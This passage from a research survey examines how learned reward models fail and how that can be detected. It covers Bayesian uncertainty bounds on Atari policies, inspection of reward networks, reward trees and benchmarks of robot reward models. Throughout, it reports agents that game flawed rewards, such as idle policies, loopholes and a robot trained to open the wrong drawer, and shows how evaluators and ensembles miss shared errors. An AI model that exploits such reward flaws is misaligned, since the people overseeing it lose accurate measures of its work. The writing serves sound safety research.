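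The results for Breakout were less clear. For this game, Brown and colleagues also evaluated a strong policy trained on the most probable reward. The last two columns give the results after they ranked some of the agents' attempts.

| Breakout policy | True score | Average prediction | Lower bound | Average after new rankings | Bound after new rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
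| B | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Strong | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Idle | 0.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

At first, the best policy had by far the worst bound. The idle policy, which never launches the ball, had a better bound than the best policy and a slightly better one than policy A.

Brown and colleagues suggest that the false alarm arose because the best demonstration scored only 32. None of the demonstrations reached the top layers of bricks, so the ranking was consistent with a reward for hitting only the lower bricks. A more general reason is that twelve demonstrations can differ in at most 11 independent directions, while the reward has 64 weights. The ranking provides no information about the remaining directions, so the samples spread out there as far as the prior allows.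 A policy that moves far in those directions gets a low bound whether it plays very well or exploits a flaw. A low bound is therefore a good reason to have someone watch the agent before deciding whether to reject it.

The opposite mistake occurred in Seaquest, where the idle policy had a lower bound of 842.5 and the bounds for the four ordinary policies were at most 25.4. Nearly all the sampled rewards gave the idle policy a high return, so the lower bound did not flag it. Part of the cause may be the prior, which excludes any reward that gives the worst demonstration a negative return. This favours rewards that are positive on average, which usually give longer attempts higher returns.

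In Enduro and Space Invaders, the idle policy had the lowest bound, but it also had the lowest average prediction, so the bound added nothing. Beam Rider is therefore the only one of the five games in which the bound clearly exposed an idle policy that the average would have missed.

### Ranking the agent's own attempts

To correct the Breakout results, Brown and colleagues ranked one attempt by the strong policy above all 12 demonstrations and one by the idle policy below them, then ran the sampler again. The strong policy's bound rose from −370.2 to 289.1 and the idle policy's fell to −13.5, which put all six policies in the right order. In Seaquest, ranking a single 3,000-step stretch of idleness lowered the idle policy's bound from 842.5 to −578.2.

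This takes a person very little work, and re-running the sampler takes only minutes. But the test is partly circular, because the two policies whose bounds improved most were the two that had just been ranked. Brown and colleagues didn't train a new agent on the corrected posterior to see whether it found another flaw. Tien and colleagues' agents still performed poorly after 50 rounds of such comparisons, so one round may not be enough.

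Someone also has to know which attempts to rank. Several recent methods automatically choose the comparisons whose answers would most reduce uncertainty about the reward. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) does this with sampled weights, focusing on features that earlier human input left uncertain. Such a method would probably have selected comparisons involving the strong Breakout policy. It would have been unlikely to select ones testing idleness in Seaquest, because the sampled rewards all gave the same answer there.

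### People who play badly on purpose

One of the researchers also recorded games in which they deliberately misbehaved. In Beam Rider, the "adversarial" player moved and fired constantly but tried not to hit any enemies, while the "worst" player never fired and steered into enemy bullets. In Enduro, one player repeatedly passed cars and then let them pass back, one stayed beside the last car, and one rammed as many cars as possible.

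| Game | Behaviour | Average prediction | Lower bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Good | 12.4 | 5.8 | 1,092 |
| Beam Rider | Bad | 10.7 | 4.5 | 396 |
| Beam Rider | Adversarial | 8.4 | 2.4 | 176 |
| Beam Rider | Worst | 6.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Enduro | Good | 246.7 | −113.2 | 177 |
| Enduro | Passes and gets passed | 230.0 | −130.4 | 44 |
| Enduro | Stays beside the last car | 190.8 | −160.6 | 0 |
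| Enduro | Rams cars | 148.4 | −214.3 | 0 |

The bounds ranked all the behaviours sensibly, and the adversarial player's busy movements earned little credit. But the averages gave the same ranking, so these results are mostly evidence for the learned features, not for the bound. A negative bound means nothing by itself, because even the good Enduro player has one. The weights have an arbitrary scale, so the bound is useful only for comparing policies.

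Within each of these games, all the attempts had the same length. In Space Invaders the lengths varied, and a player who hid behind a barrier without firing got a bound of 39.0, higher than the 25.9 of a player who shot two columns of aliens and scored 315. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps, the three players who had tried to shoot aliens ranked highest.

The bound can still mislead when all policies play for the same length of time. In another Beam Rider test, where each policy played for 2,000 steps, the bound was correctly lowest for an agent that survived by darting left and right between the enemies' lines of fire. But even this cautious estimate ranked a policy trained on the learned reward above a better one trained on the game score. The first had a bound of 38.1 and a true score of 649, while the second had a bound of 19.5 and a true score of 2,135.

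### What the guarantee depends on

The policy's true expected return should be above the bound with at least 95% probability. Brown and colleagues state that the bound is safe only if the pre-trained features are good, the preferences are accurate and the sampler mixes quickly. The bound also applies to the average return over many runs, so it doesn't protect against a policy that usually does well but occasionally fails badly.

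A sampler has *mixed* when it has explored the whole posterior and its starting point no longer affects the samples. If it gets stuck in one region, the samples agree too closely and the bound is too high. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), an earlier version of the work, plots three of the 65 weights used for Breakout. These seemed to mix well, which is reassuring, but the plots don't show the other 62. Inaccurate preferences are harder to notice, because a consistent mistake by the judge shifts all the samples in the same direction.

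The features are the weakest point. If one that matters is missing, as with the noisy motor earlier, more comparisons only make a wrong answer look more certain. The posterior doesn't reveal this, because it only shows how likely each available reward is relative to the others. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm down to keep cups close to the table, when the robot has no feature for that distance.

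The 2019 version of Bayesian REX, which learned its features from the ranking loss alone, seems to have had this problem. In Beam Rider, a policy that scored 879 had a bound of 61.2, while one that scored 2,619 had a bound of 9.6. Brown and Niekum suspected that the features had overfitted to the rankings, and the four extra pre-training tasks were a response to this. Those tasks aren't enough on their own either. When the 2020 study left out the ranking loss, agents scored zero in Enduro and less than 200 in Beam Rider.

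Bobu and colleagues try to detect a missing feature by inferring β along with the weights. If a person's behaviour looks almost random under every available reward, the estimate of β is low, and the robot can conclude that it doesn't understand the person. This works best with few features. They warn that a richer set can often explain the input well enough that a missing feature looks like slight noise. Twelve demonstrations and 64 features are an extreme case. Unless the demonstrations' feature totals happen to be linearly dependent, some set of weights reproduces any ranking of the 12, even a random one. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the right features are present.

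Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved a related limit for groups of reward models. Each model's score is the true quality of an answer plus that model's error. If we add any amount to the true quality and subtract it from every model's error, all the scores stay the same. We therefore can't detect an error that all the models share from their scores alone, however many models there are. Detecting it takes outside evidence, such as a person's ranking of an idle attempt.

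Averaging doesn't remove a shared error either. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance of the error to 60% of a single model's, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 50.5%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble converges on the bias its members share. Averaging also fails to remove shared errors in practice. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the average judgement of four models at first got better at school mathematics problems, but with longer training its accuracy fell while the average judgement kept rising.

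### Ensembles and dropout

Two simpler methods also produce a range of rewards. An *ensemble* trains several networks from different random starting points. *Dropout* trains one network while randomly switching off some of its weights, then predicts repeatedly with different weights switched off. Brown and colleagues tested an ensemble of five T-REX networks and 50 random dropout patterns on the same games. Their appendix gives every bound, so readers can count how often each method ordered policies A to D correctly and placed the idle policy below all four.

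| Method | Games with A to D in the right order | Games with the idle policy last |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian REX | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Ensemble | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

No method is best at both ordering the ordinary policies and catching the idle policy. Dropout ordered the ordinary policies perfectly but failed to catch the idle policy in Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest. In Seaquest, it gave the idle policy a bound of 10,478.5, compared with 214.2 for policy D. Dropout also has a theoretical weakness. Its spread doesn't shrink to zero as the data grow, so it may not measure uncertainty about the reward at all.

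The ensemble caught the idle policy in every game, but disagreement between its networks wasn't needed, because its average prediction for that policy was also the lowest of the five. In Seaquest, where an agent trained on the ensemble scored zero, the ensemble gave lower average returns to policies B, C and D than to A, although A scored less than half as much. A's games were also about half as long. The networks had apparently learned to penalise long games, which happens to give the right result for an agent that idles for 99,994 steps.

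Newer comparisons also find no clear winner. *RewardUQ* (2026) tested several methods on reward models for language models, including a Bayesian last layer on frozen features, much like Bayesian REX. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but only when the frozen network had already been trained as a reward model. With features from a general language model, methods that adjusted the whole network did better. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats both the last layer's weights and the features as uncertain.

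*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) accounts for uncertainty in earlier layers as well as the last. The method first trains the whole network briefly and records the main directions in which its weights move. It then keeps a probability distribution over positions along those few directions and updates it after each answer. On simulated control tasks, the method predicted preferences at least as well as four other Bayesian approaches, including ensembles and dropout, and ran much faster. It does not measure uncertainty outside the chosen directions.

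### Training an agent to be cautious or curious

So far the posterior has served only to evaluate finished policies. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, used it during training. Their agent maximises

λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × (average return under the worst rewards),

where the average and the worst cases are taken over the sampled rewards, and λ sets the balance. The objective comes from *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), which applied it to small problems. With a 5% cut-off, the second term is the mean of the worst 5% of predictions. The 5th percentile itself would be less safe, because it can't show how bad those worst cases are. If 4% of the rewards make a policy catastrophic, the percentile may not change at all.

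In one test, a simulated robot had to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border area after learning from only three comparisons. The average of the sampled rewards valued being in the white area about as much as collecting rubbish, but many of the sampled rewards penalised being there, so staying there was risky. An agent trained on the average collected 1.6 pieces per attempt, while the cautious agent collected 8.4. In a second test, a robot arm's demonstrations never entered a certain region. The sampled weights for that region ranged from −1 to +1, and their average happened to be positive. An agent trained on the average spent 13.5 steps per attempt in the region, compared with 1.7 for the cautious agent, which spent at least as long at the target as the other agent did.

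These are large improvements, but the features were designed by hand and included everything that mattered. In the rubbish task, Javed and colleagues also reported the best value of λ, which nobody could identify without knowing the true reward. A sufficiently cautious agent might never have learned the strong Breakout policy, because its bound was so low at first.

While people are still comparing attempts, it can be better to seek out uncertainty. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a drone with a random bonus that tends to be larger where an ensemble of reward networks disagrees. The drone therefore tries manoeuvres that the networks can't yet judge, and new comparisons then correct the networks. Together with two other changes, the bonus raised performance from 55.2% to 88.4% of what an agent achieved with a hand-written reward, and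 the policies also worked on a real drone. *UBP2* (2026) similarly uses uncertainty to explore while comparisons are available, then switches to an ordinary learned policy when they run out. If the reward were frozen, such a bonus would reward the agent for entering the states where the learned reward is least reliable, and no new comparisons would correct it.

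## Looking at what the reward network responds to

A low bound from Bayesian REX can flag a suspicious policy, but it doesn't show what is wrong with the reward. Researchers can examine the reward network to find which inputs change its output. This requires neither the true reward nor, in principle, a trained agent.

### Sensitivity maps

A *sensitivity map*, also called a saliency or attention map, shows how strongly the reward depends on each part of the input. For an image, a program covers one small patch at a time and records how much the reward changes. For a list of numbers, such as joint angles, it can calculate the gradient, which measures how quickly the reward changes as each number changes.

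Brown and colleagues mapped T-REX's Atari rewards by moving a 3 × 3 pixel mask in the game's background colour over each of the four stacked frames. For each pixel, they added up the absolute changes in reward. They also searched their recordings for the frames with the highest and lowest predicted rewards.

| Game | Highest reward | Lowest reward | Most sensitive areas | Agent beat the best demonstration |
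|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Many bricks gone, ball about to hit another | No bricks gone | Bricks, and to some extent ball and paddle | Yes |
| Space Invaders | All aliens destroyed, barriers intact | Start of the game | Aliens and barriers | Yes |
| Seaquest | Submarine in fairly safe water | Enemy about to hit the submarine | Submarine and nearby enemies | Yes |
| Hero | Hard to interpret | Bomb kills the player instead of opening a wall | Player, explosion and walls | No |
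| Q\*bert | Second level of the game | Hard to interpret | Stairs, with no clear meaning | Yes, through a loophole |

The Space Invaders result is the most impressive because no demonstration had destroyed all the aliens. Brown and colleagues may be right that the networks were learning relevant features, but the maps don't separate good rewards from bad ones. The Hero map highlights sensible objects, yet the agent scored zero. In Pong, the network responded mainly to the ball, although it had learned to favour long games that nobody won.

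One reason is that these maps show only the size of each change. A reward for hitting the ball and a reward for avoiding it could produce the same map.

A gradient is more informative because it also has a sign. Tien and colleagues calculated gradients for the misleading rewards that had done well on held-out pairs. In Reacher, the true reward penalises the torque at both joints, but the learned reward penalised one torque and rewarded the other at nearly every step. The gradient map also showed the small positive weight on joint speed, and a second plot showed how widely the speeds varied during an attempt.

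In the Feeding task, the reward's gradient with respect to the spoon's position should change sign when the spoon passes the mouth. It stayed almost constant, which revealed the signed-distance error.

The gradients therefore revealed faults that ranking accuracy had missed. But they might not have predicted the resulting failures, because Tien and colleagues calculated them on attempts by agents that had already trained on the faulty rewards. The large variation in speed came from an arm that was already spinning. In Feeding, a positive gradient is correct as long as the spoon stays in front of the mouth, so a gradient map of ordinary recordings would have looked fine.

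### Altering the input

A program can construct a revealing state, so an inspector doesn't have to wait for an agent to reach one. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used sensitivity maps to guess what rule a network had learned, then tested the guess on altered inputs. They trained their networks directly on the true reward instead of on comparisons, which should have made the reward easier to learn.

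The first test used a small grid, given to the network as an 11 × 11 greyscale image. The goal was in one of two opposite corners, chosen at random for each attempt, and the agent earned 1 for covering it. The environment's code finds the goal in the image from before the move, then checks whether the agent covers it afterwards. The network's gradient, however, was much larger for the image from after the move than for the one from before.

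Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network gave 0 if a goal was visible after the move and 1 if none was. This rule is always right in ordinary attempts, because the goal disappears only when the agent covers it. They then edited the images.

| Altered input | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal in the image | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goals, agent covers one | 1 | About 0 |
| Many goals, agent covers one | 1 | Negative |

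The guess was right except for the negative values, which suggest that each visible goal lowers the reward. A test set of ordinary attempts could not have revealed this rule.

The fault did little harm. In a grid with goals in both corners, the learned reward was about 0 when the agent covered a goal and slightly negative otherwise. These values are wrong, but covering a goal still earned the most, and agents trained on the learned reward did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward. However, if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, the agent would head for that object and earn nothing under the true reward.

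The Atari results were similar. In Breakout, the learned reward depended mostly on the ball, but in Seaquest it depended mostly on the score display. Seaquest updates the displayed score at the moment the player earns points, so the network could detect scoring from the change in digits alone. Breakout updates it one step later, too late to be useful. T-REX avoids this shortcut by masking the score.

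When Michaud and colleagues removed the score from the screen, the learned reward became very noisy in Seaquest and didn't change in Breakout. Yet the true return of agents trained on the learned reward fell more in Breakout (37%, from 142 to 90) than in Seaquest (24%, from 712 to 540). Agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the score, so much of the decline probably wasn't caused by the learned reward.

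Maps and altered inputs give every change in the reward's output equal weight, whether or not it affects the best policy. Rescaling the reward changes every output but leaves the best policy the same. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can completely change the policy, even though the outputs may change very little. Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative because the methods highlight many irrelevant differences along with the major ones.

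Videos of physical robots are harder to edit convincingly, but researchers can look for recordings that differ in the relevant way. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos, using groups of examples that separate success from its usual signs. In some, the robot moves without achieving anything, puts the object in the wrong place, or completes the task and then undoes it. Scores during an attempt followed the usual sequence of events more closely than the state of the task. Other examples left out the camera view needed to judge the result, and none of the evaluators indicated that it was missing.

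These tests compare only outputs, so they can show that a video model confuses movement with success but not which parts of the image cause the confusion.

### Simplifying the reward before inspecting it

Some of the harmless differences come from potential shaping, which can make a simple reward very hard to recognise. Suppose an agent on a 10 × 10 grid earns 1 for every step that ends on a goal square in one corner, and 0 for every other step. The table shows this reward after shaping, with γ = 0.9 and a potential equal to minus the number of moves to the goal.

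| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| From 18 moves away to 17 | 0 | 2.7 |
| From 17 moves away to 18 | 0 | 0.8 |
| From 5 moves away to 4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| From 4 moves away to 5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Onto the goal | 1 | 2 |
| Staying on the goal | 1 | 1 |

The shaped reward has the same optimal policies as the unshaped reward, but someone who saw only the shaped one might think that the designer wanted the agent in the far corner. In that corner, a step towards the goal earns more than reaching the goal does, and even a step away from the goal earns something.

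Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, proposed removing this kind of clutter before inspecting the reward. Their program searches for a potential Φ whose shaping makes the reward as simple as possible. One measure of simplicity is the average absolute reward, which is low when most rewards are close to zero. Another is the average absolute difference between successive rewards, which is low when the reward changes smoothly. In the example, choosing the distance itself as Φ cancels the shaping and leaves the original reward. The program only needs to query the learned reward, so it works with any kind of network.

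In 10 × 10 grids, the search recovered a reward close to the original from three shaped versions, including one with random potentials. Learned rewards were much harder to simplify. A reward learned from preference comparisons still looked very noisy after simplification, and the goal was only somewhat easier to see. Rewards from adversarial IRL were even further from the true reward.

In mountain car, where an underpowered car has to get up a hill, the search made the learned rewards simpler but again left noise. The search had produced clean results from shaped versions of the true reward, so Jenner and Gleave concluded that the remaining noise was probably real error in the learned rewards. This doesn't show whether the error would mislead an agent. They also plotted the mountain car rewards only along expert attempts, where behaviour that exploits the reward wouldn't appear.

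Simplifying a reward can also hide a problem, because shaping can make a reward easier or harder to learn from. An inspector might approve the simplified version even though the agent fails to learn from the original.

### Rewards in the form of a tree

Another solution is to learn a reward that people can read from the start. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) does this with a decision tree. Each state goes through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the distance to the goal is at least 1.16, until it reaches a *leaf*, which has a fixed reward.

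The algorithm first estimates each attempt's return from the comparisons and divides it equally among the steps. A leaf's reward is the average value of the steps that end up in it. Suppose one of two ten-step attempts has an estimated return of 8 and spends six steps near the target, while the other has an estimated return of 2 and spends one step there. The leaf for "near" gets (6 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2)/7 ≈ 0.71, and the leaf for "far" gets (4 × 0.8 + 9 × 0.2)/13 ≈ 0.38. The algorithm keeps adding the test that best separates high values from low ones, then removes tests that improve the separation too little to justify their complexity.

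Because every step of a good attempt gets equal credit, the tree can easily reward things that merely accompany success. This happened when 62 people compared attempts at several tasks, including driving a simulated car to a goal. Agents trained on the resulting reward sometimes reached the goal and sometimes did not move towards it. The top of the tree sensibly gave the highest reward close to the goal, but further down, the tree penalised leaving a narrow horizontal corridor and rewarded facing away from the goal.

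Bewley and Lecue traced the corridor to the recordings, in which the car always started in the middle, facing right, and most successful attempts drove straight ahead. The tree made the error easy to locate, but the researchers describe this as diagnosing agents that had already failed.

In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) measured how much performance agents lose when rewards are learned as readable trees instead of neural networks. On three simulated aircraft tasks, they compared agents trained on each kind of learned reward with agents that used the true reward, and expressed the loss as a share of the gap between the true-reward agents and random behaviour. The median loss was 12%, 4% and 5% with trees, and 0%, −3% and 1% with neural networks.

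One of their trees, for following another jet at a set distance, had 17 leaves and had correctly learned that flying below an altitude of 50 is bad. But the ideal distance was 20, and the tree had no test for any distance below 43.3. It also used features that don't affect the true reward. Despite these visible faults, the agent trained on it did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. A readable reward therefore doesn't solve the problem that Michaud and colleagues found, because a person still has to work out which faults matter.

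### Finding a fault before training

*Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) comes closest to a successful prediction. Each test in its trees gives a probability of going left or right, so the usual Bradley-Terry loss can train the whole tree at once, even on images. To see what a test does, Kalra and Brown sort images by this probability and look at the two extremes.

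The first experiment used CartPole, with a true reward of 1 for each step that the pole stays within 12° of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. The training attempts were random, and the pole usually fell long before the cart reached its limit. A tree with three tests showed that the learned reward depended on the pole's angle but had no clear limit on the cart's position.

This did not show up in ordinary training, where agents trained on the tree's reward scored 200 out of 200, the same as agents trained on the true reward. When the cart started near the edge of the permitted range, agents trained on the tree's reward scored 7.7, while those trained on the true reward scored 172. Agents trained on a neural network's reward failed in the same way, scoring 20.7.

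The tree revealed a fault that led to a real failure. But this wasn't a blind prediction, because the researchers knew the training data were biased and chose the starting position to expose that bias.

In Beam Rider, a more realistic case, Kalra and Brown trained trees on the T-REX demonstrations and found a test that gave a high reward when a shot was about to hit an enemy but none once it had hit. The screen flashes yellow both when an enemy is destroyed and when the player loses a life, so the tree had apparently learned to associate the flash with low reward. Agents trained on this reward moved to one side of the screen, stayed alive and never fired.

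Kalra and Brown report that they could detect the fault before training. The fault only partly matches the behaviour, though, since a reward for shots about to hit should encourage firing. Agents trained on a T-REX network also stopped firing in this study, so the behaviour may have had a cause unrelated to the yellow flash.

In Breakout, the tree gave reward for bricks being gone instead of for the ball hitting a brick. This is also a fault by the standard applied to Beam Rider, but it led to behaviour that looked right.

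The method becomes less useful as tasks get harder. A tree with 15 tests was difficult to read even in a grid world made of handwritten digits. On Atari, agents trained on rewards from trees typically scored well below agents trained with the same algorithm on rewards from a T-REX network. The trees also worked best when the reward was a weighted average over all the leaves, which makes it harder to trace a reward to a few decisions.

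Inspection can find faults that ranking accuracy misses, but these studies don't show how reliably it predicts failure. In a convincing test, inspectors would examine a mix of sound and faulty rewards and predict which ones would produce bad agents, before any agents were trained on them. This would also measure false alarms, which the Breakout tree, the two-goal grid and the aircraft task suggest could be common.

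## Testing robot reward models before and during training

Before relying on a robot reward model, people usually check that its scores separate successful attempts from failed ones and that a robot trained on those scores succeeds more often. Two studies from late 2026 tested more than this. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* introduced RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark that uses recorded videos to test what the scores respond to. *CriticHack* trained robot policies on learned rewards and counted the successes and one kind of failure.

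### Four ways to look successful

The 1,117 videos in RRM-Bench-1K show learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five types of robot. In most recordings of robots, movement, elapsed time and the state of the task advance together, so a reward model's score could rise in response to any of them. The benchmark concentrates on attempts in which the three do not advance together.

| Contrast | Example | What a sound score should do |
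|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot wipes the table but the stain remains | Stay below the score of an attempt that removes the stain |
| Broken constraint | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | Stay below the score of a correct placement |
| Success later lost | The robot shelves a book, then knocks the shelf over | Fall when the shelf falls |
| Decisive view missing | A wrist camera can't see inside the drawer | Show that the evidence is insufficient |

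Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed, failed or undone, and a program turned these marks into a reference score that can rise or fall. The 27 evaluators were 19 specialised robot reward models, seven general vision-language models and one model that chooses between fixed answers.

For the first two contrasts, the researchers counted how many of 34 failed attempts received a final score at least as high as the median completed attempt at the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, a large specialised model, and 9% for Robometer, but 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for VLAC-8B.

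Broken constraints were the hardest case when the evaluators judged progress during an attempt. The general models often detected when a robot dropped something, but when it put an object in the wrong place, they predicted a setback hardly more often than at any other moment. Robometer did better, but no specialised model detected more than half of these errors. Unlike a drop, a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model compares the destination with the instruction.

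When a robot lost progress it had already made, Robometer lowered its score 55% of the time and RoboReward never did. These figures are rough because they come from 66 moments in seven attempts. In the video of the falling shelf, the scores from five of the nine plotted models dropped almost to zero, but two models ended with a higher score than before the shelf fell.

Hiding the decisive camera view made 24 of 26 evaluators less accurate, and none could report that the evidence was missing. On 22 videos that showed nothing relevant to the task, six of the seven general models reported progress at 55% to 99% of the steps when they compared successive frames, partly because the prompt forced them to choose between progress and regress. When the same models scored a whole sequence and could repeat a value, their scores barely changed. Extra cameras helped several models that have a separate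 input for each view.

### Why a clock can pass the older test

A common test of these models measures how closely their scores correlate with elapsed time in successful videos. A program that ignores the video and outputs the elapsed time gets a perfect 1, so Robometer's correlation of 0.94 on Liang and colleagues' test scenes is less impressive than it looks. Tian and colleagues had also found this measure inadequate because it doesn't capture how a robot carries out the task.

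On RRM-Bench-1K, RoboReward's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with elapsed time, among the highest for specialised models, but it was the worst of those models at detecting setbacks. The researchers also looked at 131 attempts in which the task went backwards or ended unfinished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the scores tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task in most of these attempts. Robometer's scores did so in 75% of them.

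A test that includes setbacks can still be too easy if setbacks are rare. About 90% of the changes in the benchmark are improvements. A predictor that always outputs "progress" beat half of the specialised models on a measure that gives improvements and setbacks equal weight.

The final scores were much more useful. The tenth of attempts that Robometer scored highest were all complete successes. For RoboReward, 93% of the top tenth were complete successes, compared with 47% of a random selection. In tasks where some attempts got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice.

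According to the survey, the best models are therefore fit for choosing among finished attempts and filtering training data, but none is yet fit for rewarding a robot step by step or monitoring it as it works. Filtering only requires ranking existing attempts roughly correctly. A policy in training produces new attempts and repeats whatever scores well, so it needs a far more reliable reward. The benchmark didn't include any training, so it can't show how much damage a given fault would do.

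### A robot that learns to open the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, a simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above it is already partly open. If the robot fails the task and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further, the attempt counts as a *wrong-object failure*.

The researchers started with a diffusion policy, which produces movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. After learning from demonstrations, it opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. They then trained it with PPO on several rewards, for 5,040 attempts per run, and tested each resulting policy on the same 512 starting conditions. The simulator determined the outcomes, so the reward models had no part in the evaluation. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

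| Reward used in training | Runs | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward's grade | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion of the task | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five Robometer runs increased both success and wrong-object failures. Training on true completion raised success at least as much, and its small change in wrong-object failures was within the margin of error. Someone who watched only the success rate would have concluded that Robometer worked. The policies trained on Robometer and on true completion ended about equally far from the initial policy, so the difference in wrong-object failures wasn't due to one reward changing the policy more.

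Liang and colleagues had already found that RoboReward often gives top scores for moving the wrong object, and that Robometer was more reliable. But Robometer had the same fault on the drawer task. In a related set of drawer attempts, its success probability passed 0.6, the threshold its training recipe uses to declare success, in 73% of real successes and 89% of wrong-object failures.

The researchers then ran the policies on a physical Franka arm without any further training, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

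| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer training nearly tripled the rate of wrong-object failures. The size of the 14.2-point gap between the two trained policies is uncertain (95% interval about 4 to 25 points), but each of the three Robometer runs opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three completion runs.

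### How a good overall score hides the fault

The *AUROC* is the usual measure of how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 on the initial policy's 512 attempts. When wrong-object failures were the only failures included, its AUROC was 0.539, barely better than guessing.

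The overall figure is an average over all the failures, and few of them involved the wrong drawer. There were 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, most of which made little progress and were easy to recognise. The AUROC for successes against these other failures was 0.914, so the overall value is

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850.

Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76.

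The researchers tested whether Robometer's scores depended on which drawer the instruction named by changing the instruction and scoring the same videos again. With "pick up the cup", all the scores fell sharply. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, against 0.60 for those that opened the top one. The scores evidently depended on the kind of task but not on the object. Robometer's training data paired videos with instructions for different tasks, which may not be enough to teach the difference between two drawers. The researchers recommend adding examples of the same action on another object in the scene.

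### Which outcomes training makes more common

A simple rule explains how success and wrong-object failures can rise together. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the initial policy, so that a large β keeps the policy close to where it started. Let qᵢ be the share of attempts that end in outcome i before training, pᵢ the share afterwards and rᵢ the reward. Training then maximises

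Σ pᵢrᵢ − β Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one outcome to another can't improve the total, so the derivative rᵢ − β log(pᵢ/qᵢ) − β must be the same for every outcome. Solving for pᵢ gives the same formula as the penalty for departing from recorded behaviour, with the initial policy in place of the recordings:

pᵢ ∝ qᵢ exp(rᵢ/β).

Each outcome's new share is its old share times exp(rᵢ/β), rescaled so that all the shares add up to 1. The table shows an invented example with β = 0.5.

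| Outcome | Share before | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.84 | 34% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.63 | 25% |
| Neither | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 41% |

The reward correctly ranks opening the right drawer above opening the wrong one, but both become more common at the expense of attempts that open neither. Under weak optimisation, where β is large, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its reward is above the average, which is 0.38 here. Opening the wrong drawer earns more than that because most attempts open neither drawer, and their low rewards pull the average down.

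In this example, much stronger optimisation would eventually stop the robot from choosing the wrong drawer, because the right one scores slightly higher. But real rewards vary within each outcome, and strong optimisation favours the outcome with the highest individual scores. In a restricted version of the experiment, training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns, and the highest-scoring ones mostly led to the wrong drawer. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

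The main experiments used PPO without this exact penalty, so the rule only approximates their results. The researchers chose β to match the rise in reward in the Robometer runs. With that β, the rule predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, while the measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. Reweighting can only change how often the initial policy's existing behaviours occur, so it can't account for any new ones that training creates.

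### Predicting the failure before training

A stricter test is to make the prediction first. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. When the decoy was nearly red, Robometer gave higher scores to whichever cube was taken from the second position.

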